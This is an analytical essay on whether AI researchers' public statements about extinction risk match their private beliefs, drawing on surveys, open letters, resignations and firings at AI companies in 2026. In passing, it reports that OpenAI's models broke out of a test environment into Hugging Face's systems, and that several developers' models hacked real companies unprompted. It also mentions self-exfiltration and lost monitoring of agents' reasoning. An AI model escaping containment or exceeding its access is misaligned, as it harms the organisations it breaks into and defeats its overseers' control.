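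Nearly a quarter of the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" stayed anonymous. They may have been worried about future employers, immigration officials or online abuse, or may simply dislike publicity. Anonymous signers don't necessarily hold more extreme opinions than named ones. One anonymous signer from Meta thought people had exaggerated the advanced security capabilities of frontier models, while Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic, who gave her name, called the industry's course "insane and suicidal".

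Employees can also sign to please their leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is near the top of the list, and some of his employees may have wanted him to see their names on it too. An anonymous signature can't earn a signer that kind of credit, so it is probably better evidence of sincerity than a named one, but readers can't ask the signer what she meant.

Several of these letters were also meant to correct what researchers believed about one another. The Center for AI Safety wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines said he signed "Pacing the Frontier" to create common knowledge. The employees who wrote to Google and OpenAI said the Pentagon's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us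 know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

### Estimates from named researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not unreasonable. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* collects this and other estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10 per cent over the same period. Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophe to civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is nearly certain of disaster if companies build superhuman AI with present methods.

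Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with Hinton, has compared the industry's course to playing Russian roulette with humanity. This is a metaphor, so it would be silly to treat the 17 per cent chance from one bullet in a six-chamber revolver as his forecast. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, but "meaningful" could mean 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

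Yann LeCun, the third winner of the award, did not sign the 2023 statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. He dismisses percentages of this kind as gut feelings. Hinton has also said that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess, but the two disagree about whether such a guess is worth acting on.

Hinton's 10 per cent matches the median in AI Impacts' anonymous survey, but his claim was bolder because it was about the death of every human within ten years, while the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment and set no deadline. Still, a quarter of respondents gave at least 25 per cent, so among these public estimates only Yudkowsky's is far outside the usual range.

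### Two silent majorities

People on both sides of the argument believe that most researchers quietly agree with them. On the sceptical side, Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports the University College London team's complaint that a few powerful people were drowning out the wide range of views among researchers. Karanam, a member of the team, answers the question in her title, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not". She contrasts the headlines about extinction with nearly 4,000 researchers who mostly worry about other things.

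Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". An anonymous signer of "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that people inside the companies are debating whether AI will advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, took the letter as unmistakable evidence that many employees are terrified. Some signers do say they are scared, but only 70 of the first 1,134 left a public comment, and employees could sign because they want a plan without being terrified.

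These claims are about different people, so both could be true. Most people who publish AI papers might worry mainly about fake news while most Anthropic staff worry about extinction.

Both sides should say in advance what would prove them wrong. AI Impacts' results already count against the view that only a vocal minority takes extinction seriously. Karanam's narrower claim, about what researchers worry about most, would be weakened if most respondents named loss of control or extinction when the same question was repeated in a representative survey.

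An anonymous survey of staff at the frontier companies, with a high response rate, would be strong evidence against a frightened majority if most respondents put the chance of extinction this decade below 1 per cent. The existing surveys reached too few of these people to settle the matter. Karanam reports that 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk as their main worry, and that this share was about the same in industry as in universities. This counts slightly against the idea that people in industry are much more frightened, but most of them work outside the frontier companies.

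Coxon's claim about executives is harder to test because there are so few executives that a survey recording employer and seniority would identify the respondent. Dated private messages would be better evidence, as they were for the virologists.

Anonymous surveys usually understate an unpopular opinion by only a few percentage points, which makes it hard for either side to argue that it has a silent majority whose members lie even on anonymous forms. If 20 per cent of respondents say they are worried, more than 30 per cent of all respondents would have to be hiding their worry for the worried to be a majority.

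### How honest speakers can misrepresent a field

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and half of them think AI might cause human extinction. Of the 500 who think so, 10 per cent say so publicly. Of the other 500, 2 per cent publicly say the opposite. Journalists hear 50 warnings and 10 reassurances, so 83 per cent of the researchers they hear from are worried, compared with 50 per cent of the field. An anonymous survey that everyone answered would reveal this 33-point gap between public statements and the field's views, even though no researcher misstated their own view.

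People can keep quiet without being under any pressure to do so. People ring the gas company when they smell gas, but have no reason to ring when they don't.

The odds that a speaker holds a view are the odds in the whole field multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' rates of speaking, which here is 10/2, or 5. If a fifth of the field were worried, the odds that a speaker was worried would be 1/4 × 5, or 5 to 4. Worried researchers would then make up 56 per cent of the speakers, which would make a small minority look like a majority.

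The 490 silent sceptics may have nothing they want to say, or they may be censoring themselves because they worry that colleagues would call them reckless. Nobody could tell which explanation is right by counting the people who speak.

An open letter is even more selective, because it records only people who agree with it. It gives a minimum number of people willing to endorse its text, but not the share of their colleagues who would agree. The evening "Pacing the Frontier" came out, Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The other 90 per cent at Anthropic may have disagreed, been on holiday or not heard about the letter.

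The figure for Google DeepMind is doubtful even as a count, because Trask divided 199 signers by the 10,219 employees he found on LinkedIn, but some signers work elsewhere in Google. Axios puts the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at nearly 200,000, and 199 people are 0.1 per cent of that.

### Different questions, people and dates

Researchers state a belief when they answer a survey question about the chance of extinction, but when they sign an open letter they are usually supporting a policy. People with very different beliefs signed "Pacing the Frontier". One signer, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, wrote that an indefinite ban on AI development may soon be urgent. Another, his colleague Dylan Moore, wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. A third, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet.

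The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also points out how much the signers disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thinks slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but would rather have a careful plan than a panicked one. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who talked to many of the signers, says they don't want a pause.

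The organisers had good reason to choose words that such different people could accept. thezvi argues that they got as many important signatures as they could for a letter that says as much as this one does, partly by not spelling out the full danger. He also quotes a complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that "emerging risks" could mean today's hacking incidents to a reader and human extinction to a signer. Vague wording lets more people sign honestly, but it also makes each signature weaker evidence of what that person believes.

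Someone can also believe the risk is high and refuse to sign. She might give extinction a 30 per cent chance but think that a government with the power to slow AI would abuse that power.

AI Impacts' survey asked anonymous respondents about both probability and policy. About 51 per cent gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, but only 34 per cent preferred slower development, a 17-point difference even among anonymous answers. Comparing the 51 per cent with the share of researchers who publicly demand a slowdown would therefore probably show a gap even if every researcher were candid.

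The surveys and "Pacing the Frontier" also differ in who took part and when. Both large surveys are from 2024 and reached mostly researchers who publish. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" all worked for AI companies, and they include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. They signed in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A researcher who gave a low number in 2024 and signed in 2026 may have changed her mind because of the news.

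### How much a gap should change anyone's mind

A gap can arise for many reasons besides conformity, so finding one is weak evidence that people conform. Suppose, using invented figures, that a comparison like this would show a gap in 70 per cent of fields where people conform and in 50 per cent of fields where they don't. Finding a gap would then multiply the odds of conformity by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Someone who had thought conformity 50 per cent likely should now think it 58 per cent likely.

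Finding no gap would be slightly more informative than finding one. There is no gap in 30 per cent of the conforming fields and 50 per cent of the others, so this result would multiply the odds of conformity by 0.6, lowering a 50 per cent chance to 38 per cent.

Collecting more letters doesn't help much, because the people who like signing letters probably signed several of them, so the gaps between one survey and five letters aren't independent. Five independent gaps would multiply the odds by 1.4 five times, or about 5.4 altogether.

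A better comparison helps much more. If researchers put the same question to the same kind of people in the same week, a gap might appear only 5 per cent of the time when there was no conformity. A single gap would then multiply the odds of conformity by 14, raising its probability from 50 to 93 per cent.

### Four possible results

Suppose somebody carries out such a comparison, and counts as worried anyone who gives extinction at least a 10 per cent chance.

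If 45 per cent of AI researchers say they are worried when they answer anonymously but only 30 per cent do under their own names, some are probably hiding their worry, and public statements understate it. Most researchers would still not be worried, even in private. The gap also wouldn't show that employers are to blame, because researchers might be more afraid of looking gullible to their colleagues.

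If 30 per cent of researchers said anonymously that they worried about extinction and 45 per cent said so by name, they would seem to be exaggerating their worry in public. Perhaps the people they want to impress regard worry as a sign of seriousness. But the gap wouldn't show that the concern is only a pose, because 30 per cent would still express it anonymously.

Finding 40 per cent both ways would suggest that few people adjust their answers for that audience, provided the survey was large enough to detect a difference. It wouldn't rule out internalised conformity, and people might still keep quiet outside the survey, where nobody asks them directly.

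Matching anonymous and named figures for the whole sample could hide opposite gaps, for example if worry is 15 points lower by name among company researchers and 15 points higher by name among an equal number of university researchers. This would suggest that researchers in different places feel pressure in different directions, not that the field as a whole speaks freely or hides its fear. The organisers would need to choose the groups in advance, because about one in 20 ways of dividing the sample can be expected to show a "significant" difference by chance.

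### If researchers do conform, is the risk real?

Proof that AI researchers misstate their beliefs would not show whether AI is likely to kill anyone. If a shopkeeper pays a witness to say that his shop was open on Tuesday, her statement is worthless as evidence, but the shop may still have been open.

A reader who starts out giving some catastrophe a 20 per cent chance might lower her estimate to 5 per cent after hearing that nearly every expert dismisses it. If she later learns that the experts were afraid to say anything else, she should go back towards 20 per cent, but she has little reason to go higher.

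She might gain one if she also learned what the experts privately believe. Its value depends on whether the experts studied the problem themselves, and few respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had thought about it a great deal.

The reasons researchers give are more useful here than the number who hold a view. Hubinger says that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human intentions and isn't clearly on track to find one. Whether that is true doesn't depend on whether people are afraid to repeat it, and other researchers can examine the claim by looking at the company's existing methods.

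### A study that could find out

Randomly assigning researchers to answer anonymously or under their own names gives a fair comparison only if few of those asked to give their names refuse.

Suppose the organisers ask 1,000 researchers to answer anonymously and another 1,000 to answer by name. In the anonymous group, 600 reply and 300 of them (50 per cent) say they are worried. In the named group, 450 reply and 180 of them (40 per cent) say they are worried. People may be playing down their worry when named, but the same gap could appear if everybody told the truth and the named group lost 150 people who would have answered anonymously, 120 of them worried. Removing the same mix of people from the anonymous group leaves 180 worried out of 450, which matches the named result.

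The organisers could avoid this problem by asking for permission before they toss the coin.

1. They draw names at random from a single list, such as everyone who published at the main AI conferences in the past year plus the research staff of the frontier companies.
2. They ask each person whether she would answer one question about AI risk if they might publish her answer under her name.
3. Those who say no get the question on an anonymous form, which also asks why they declined.
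4. Those who say yes are split at random. Half get the same anonymous form, and half answer by name, knowing that anyone will be able to read their answers.

Everyone would get the same question in the same week, for example "What is the chance that AI will cause human extinction before 2100?" Among those who agreed to be named, a difference between the half who answered under their names and the half who answered anonymously would show that being named changes what people say. The anonymous answers of those who declined to be named would show which views the public doesn't hear because some people won't speak publicly. If those who declined are more worried than the others, public debate makes the field look calmer than it is, even if everyone who takes part is honest. Their reasons for declining would help distinguish people who were afraid from those who were restricted by employment contracts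 or disliked publicity.

People who agree to be named are probably the least afraid, so the experiment would understate how much pressure their colleagues feel. Those in the anonymous half have just agreed that the organisers might publish their names, so they may not trust a promise of anonymity. Collecting their answers on a separate website, without personal links, would help. The organisers would also have to publish the named answers, because researchers would soon hear if they didn't and would stop believing them.

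An 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two halves would require about 390 people in each. If half of all respondents agreed to be named, a survey the size of AI Impacts' most recent one, which had 1,580 respondents, would be just large enough. Detecting a 5-point difference would require about 1,560 people in each half, or about 6,200 respondents if half agreed to be named. At a 10 per cent response rate, that would mean inviting about 62,000 researchers. Studying companies and universities separately with the same precision would require about twice as many people, and the frontier companies may not employ enough researchers for this.

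## Whose disapproval AI researchers say they fear

If AI researchers adjust what they say about risk, they must be doing it for some audience. In Blair and colleagues' theory, misreporting depends on which audience a speaker has in mind, which answer she thinks it prefers and what it could do to her. An AI researcher's audiences include her employer, other machine-learning researchers, people who work on AI safety, politicians and the press, and they don't all want the same answer. Much of the evidence about these audiences dates from the autumn of 2026, when an unusual number of researchers began to say publicly what they had been telling one another.

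### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* quotes his claim that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was marketing, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately".

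Coxon named nobody and quoted no private conversation, so readers can't check the claim. Executives had acknowledged the danger publicly for years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". If executives softened anything in public, it was probably their tone. Someone who tells a newspaper that AI carries serious risks and tells a friend that she is terrified hasn't contradicted herself, but she leaves the newspaper's readers less alarmed than her friend.

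Messages between Anthropic employees partly support Coxon. According to a New York Times report that The Irish Times republished, one wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," and another wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." Employees in at least one chat had evidently said similar things before. But the messages don't show that executives took part, and employees who disagreed with Coxon had little reason to say so there that day.

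Several researchers then spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Their timelines differed, with Coxon's deadline at about 2030 and Hubinger's at about 2036. Samuel Marks, the head of another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone, through near-term risks, long-term ones or both.

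On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had been quiet for so long because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme", and that "now there's a bit of a dam break". But Leahy was describing other people's feelings, and it helps his campaign if the public thinks that many experts have been secretly worried.

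*OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen interviews. Some employees feared that their companies' unreleased models were too powerful ever to release safely, and suspected their leaders of caring too much about winning the race. All of these sources still insisted on anonymity eleven weeks after Coxon's resignation, though they may have done so more to protect company secrets than to hide their opinions.

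### What employers want and what they can do

An AI company has more to lose from an employee who criticises its decisions, ignores its press office or reveals its secrets than from one who says that AI is dangerous. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave 94 of the 335 pages in its share prospectus to warnings, including that AI could threaten humanity's existence. A company has legal reasons to warn investors, who may sue if it conceals a danger.

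Researchers' reasons for caution also vary by employer. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* describes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as wanting to move at full speed, so a worried researcher at Meta had more reason to be careful about speaking up than one at Anthropic.

In a 2025 debate on an online forum, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind described how employers influence what researchers say in public. Permission to talk to journalists or appear on podcasts, the researcher said, depends partly on a record of saying nothing that could become an embarrassing headline. Press offices often insist on the right to edit podcasts. Researchers learn to use jargon such as "self-exfiltration", which sounds less alarming than "escaping the data centre". The researcher tried to say only true things, but regretted that a recent interview might mislead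 people who took it as the researcher's full opinion. This is self-censorship, and it is better evidence than Leahy's account of other people because the researcher was describing their own conduct.

This researcher expected the punishment to be a loss of permission to speak to the media, and thought dismissal likely only for someone who kept giving inflammatory interviews against instructions. Then, about a week before 8 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects their recent posts. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 per cent. Wang had warned about the speed of progress towards self-improving AI. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

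Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, originally a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI's security team, while investigating a leak about the design of its models, asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear. OpenAI later fired all three. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes OpenAI's statement that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The three deny leaking secrets. Korbak, one of the three, believes that OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

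Expressing worry in public doesn't explain the firings well on its own. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, mentions that 394 of the company's employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter on slowing AI development. OpenAI clearly didn't fire everyone who signed. But employees who think the three lost their jobs for speaking out have a reason to keep quiet, even if they are wrong.

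Korbak and colleagues say the firings have made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company. Part of the fear they describe is about discussing confidential work with outside auditors rather than telling the public how likely extinction is. Zvi observes that OpenAI's current employees had not commented on the firings, but people who don't know why a colleague was fired may reasonably say nothing.

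Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the companies, in turn, are scared of their staff deciding that they are the bad guys, because this would make it harder to hire and keep good people. A researcher whom several rivals would readily hire can probably be franker than a recruiter can.

### Contracts, shares and competition law

An employee can have good reasons for silence even if nobody would think less of her for speaking. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign exit terms that would have restricted his criticism of the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise it. A former employee who has signed a non-disparagement clause (a promise not to criticise the company) may stay silent about its safety record and still tell journalists how likely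 she thinks extinction is.

Confidentiality rules also explain only some of what researchers leave unsaid. They can keep a researcher from discussing the design of an unreleased model, but her own forecast is not a trade secret, and Hubinger gave his while working at Anthropic.

Owning shares can also keep people quiet. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity was due to vest, or become his to keep. He apparently had other equity, because Zvi mentioned in *AI #195* in November that Coxon had pledged to donate it. Anthropic went public that month at a value of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring, so they have a stake in the price until then.

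Employees' shares in Anthropic give them less reason to keep quiet than it may seem. Suppose an employee owns $5 million of shares and posts a warning that lowers the price by 0.01%. Anthropic loses $150 million in value, but she loses $500. Losing her job before the rest of her shares vest could cost her far more, so the threat comes mainly from her employer.

Executives have another legal reason to be careful about what they say. Two people told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. A chief executive who would gladly stop if his rivals did may therefore avoid saying so, whatever he thinks of the danger.

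If contracts and shares explain the silence, researchers should speak freely once they have left the company and sold their shares. If they fear what other researchers will think, leaving won't help much unless they also leave the field. Many of the bluntest warnings do come from people who have left, but the most worried employees are also the most likely to leave.

### Colleagues who want different answers

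Machine-learning researchers traditionally had little patience for talk of killer AI. In 2015, Andrew Ng, one of the best-known people in the field, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Researchers review one another's papers and recommend one another for jobs, so someone who expects that reaction has a reason to give a lower estimate of the risk or change the subject. The psychology professors in Clark and colleagues' survey feared ostracism much more than being fired, but nobody appears to have asked AI researchers the same questions. Leahy's account is the main evidence that they feel pressure from their peers.

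The AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, charities and writers, rewards the opposite answer. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular in that community, urges company staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a new group for worried staff two days after Coxon resigned, and told people at AI companies that they might be wondering whether to leave too. Members of the community can't fire a researcher, but they can call her complicit, which hurts if they are her friends. A researcher who puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks her employer is behaving sensibly may prefer not to say so at one of the community's dinners. There is good evidence that people urge company researchers to sound the alarm, but little that anyone has exaggerated in response, which few people would admit to doing.

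The pressure may also vary between companies. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates Coxon's thread into Turkish, includes his view that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understand the risks well. If he and Marks are right, a junior researcher at Anthropic who wants to impress her managers has a reason to sound more worried than she is. The same ambition would make her sound calmer at a company whose managers think the worry is silly.

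A researcher who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent might call safety an interesting technical problem at a machine-learning conference, but tell friends who work on AI safety that she can't sleep. On a podcast that her employer's press office will edit, she might say that the risks are serious and that talented people are working on them. A listener would underestimate her worry from the conference talk alone and might overestimate it from the conversation with friends.

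### Politicians and reporters

American politicians disagree about which answer they want. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "HOAX" that would only help China. Senators Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for investigations of the technology, and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, described the warnings as a wake-up call. Politicians can investigate a company, regulate it or treat it as an enemy. Wiblin says some members of the Trump administration already seemed determined to hurt Anthropic however they could, so its staff had some reason to avoid provoking them.

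Reporters and readers reward vivid statements. According to paddo, Coxon's thread got 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. A researcher who has decided to quit and wants people to listen therefore has a reason to be dramatic, while one who wants to stay has a reason to be dull if she hopes to keep her permission to give interviews.

### Whether insiders should say what they think

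Participants in the 2025 forum debate disagreed about whether safety researchers at AI companies should state their views publicly. One, who had written a book arguing for a global halt, saw a great difference between saying that AI is risky and saying "please stop everyone, including us". Elected officials had noticed that company researchers hardly ever asked for a halt. Podcast listeners heard cheerful technical optimism and could easily conclude that the scientists had things under control. The author thought a dozen respected people at a single company could make franker talk acceptable there, and asked only for a friendly sentence or two at the start or end of an interview.

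The DeepMind researcher replied that speaking up inside the company would do as much good at less risk. Most safety researchers have no public profile, and their colleagues don't follow what they say outside the company, but everyone can see a comment in a company-wide channel. Bad publicity might also lead senior managers to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop taking their advice. The author answered that many eminent scientists and company heads already said such things. If a company silenced a researcher for agreeing with them, it would be using her work to look safer than it was.

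A third participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, used to agree with the DeepMind researcher but had changed sides. At OpenAI, this person had been afraid to speak publicly even when they hardly cared about keeping the job, and in hindsight they often could find nothing specific to fear. They had come to think that few people in such companies act on their own opinions, because almost everyone is watching what everyone else is watching. Fear that isn't tied to a particular audience or punishment is hard to fit into Blair and colleagues' theory.

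The disagreement was largely about whether a few frank insiders would embolden others or only lose their own influence. The DeepMind researcher would have been shocked if more than 50 company employees had been willing to call publicly for everyone to stop. Many more than that signed "Pacing the Frontier", but it didn't call for a stop, so it doesn't show whether the researcher was right. The statements by Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch within days of Coxon's resignation are better evidence that frankness spreads. The firings at OpenAI, whatever their cause, are also a reason to take the DeepMind researcher's caution seriously.

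### Old beliefs, new evidence or new pressure

Suppose that 10 per cent of the researchers at AI companies said publicly in June 2026 that they were worried about extinction, and 35 per cent did so in October. These figures and those in the table are invented. The table shows three ways the same increase could arise.

| Explanation | Worried anonymously, June | Worried anonymously, October | Worried publicly, June | Worried publicly, October |
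|---|---|---|---|---|
| People revealed what they already believed | 40% | 40% | 10% | 35% |
| New evidence changed their minds | 12% | 38% | 10% | 35% |
| People felt pressure to sound worried | 12% | 12% | 10% | 35% |

Only the anonymous answers distinguish the three, and nobody seems to have surveyed company staff anonymously at both times. The dates of what people said and did are the next best evidence.

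The first explanation is that Coxon set off a cascade of the kind Kuran described, in which each person who speaks makes it safer for the next. The staff messages fit this well, because "what we've all been saying" refers to an opinion they already held. Nolan points out that the median estimate in AI Impacts' survey was already 5 per cent in 2022. Coxon's own worry also predated the summer. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his Wall Street Journal interview, says he moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety.

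Some of the worry was already public, however. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been warning about AI for years. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026, writing that the "world is in peril". In the 2025 forum debate, a participant mentioned that Evan, presumably Hubinger, could apparently say such things at Anthropic and keep his job. Hubinger had therefore probably not been hiding his opinion before his September post, even though many people first heard it then.

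The second explanation is that people changed their minds after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Nine people told the New York Times that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met afterwards to discuss what to do, and that many agreed AI was developing too fast. The best evidence is a post by Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026): "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast." Clark was reporting a new doubt, and he posted it a few hours before Coxon resigned, so he can't have been following Coxon's example.

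The hack may also have made it easier to admit to an old worry. A researcher who feared sounding like a science-fiction fan in June could point to a real break-in by August. Both explanations are therefore consistent with so many people speaking after July. Coxon's own account combines them. He said his concern had grown gradually until "it kind of snapped", and that an outside report on the hack, published in late August, had shocked him.

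The third explanation is that researchers were under pressure to sound worried. By mid-September, several chief executives had endorsed a slowdown, and some employees were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they'd signed. Some of the later warnings may be as uninformative as the tweets that Angeli and Lowe studied from just after George Floyd's murder. But this pressure can't explain Clark's post, the July letter or the anonymous surveys, which all came earlier. It also doesn't fit the Axios interviews in November, because anonymous sources get no credit from their colleagues for sounding worried. Axios may, however, have sought out the unhappiest people.

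The dates best fit a mixture of explanations. Some researchers had been worried for years, the hack worried others, and Coxon made it easier for both groups to speak. After that, some others probably spoke up because it had become fashionable.

### The case against the alarm

Critics suspect that the warnings serve the people who make them. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports the cynical view that the leading companies want regulation because it would keep new competitors out. The warnings are also good advertising, since saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares when their staff spoke out.

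The companies' actions are better evidence for the critics than their potential gains. Wiblin, who takes the risk very seriously himself, describes a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, the US government could halt the training of a dangerous model only by proving to one federal court that the risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. States could no longer require companies to publish their safety plans. It is strange for Anthropic's leaders to want such weak government powers if they really think their industry might kill everyone. A cynic would say that a large company wants a law strict enough to burden newcomers but too weak to stop the company itself.

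In partial defence, Wiblin says Anthropic has good reason not to trust the Trump administration with broad powers over AI companies. Anthropic has also said it will rewrite the part about the states. Self-interest explains executives' behaviour much better than their employees' behaviour. Coxon gave up shares to leave, and the people who spoke to Axios were accusing their own bosses of recklessness, so they were probably not trying to promote their companies.

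Groupthink is a better explanation for the employees. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, so the company attracts people who are already worried, and they spend their days with others who agree. Coxon says many of his colleagues in the industry use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" to describe the approach of self-improving AI. Several of the best-known estimates are also close to 10 per cent. If twenty colleagues all picked up that figure from one another, they provide no more evidence than one person.

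Academics outside these companies have given similar figures in anonymous surveys, which is part of the answer, though they may have heard the famous number too. A better answer is that outsiders can check some of the reasons. Marks says that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that models from several developers have hacked into real companies without being asked to.

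Critics also ask why people who believe this keep building AI. Coxon says Anthropic's staff think nobody else would build it responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls this a trap, because stopping alone would leave the lead to whichever company worries least. The reasoning is coherent, but someone who mainly wanted to keep her salary would say the same thing. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity because he gave something up by leaving, but it is much weaker evidence about the colleagues who stayed.
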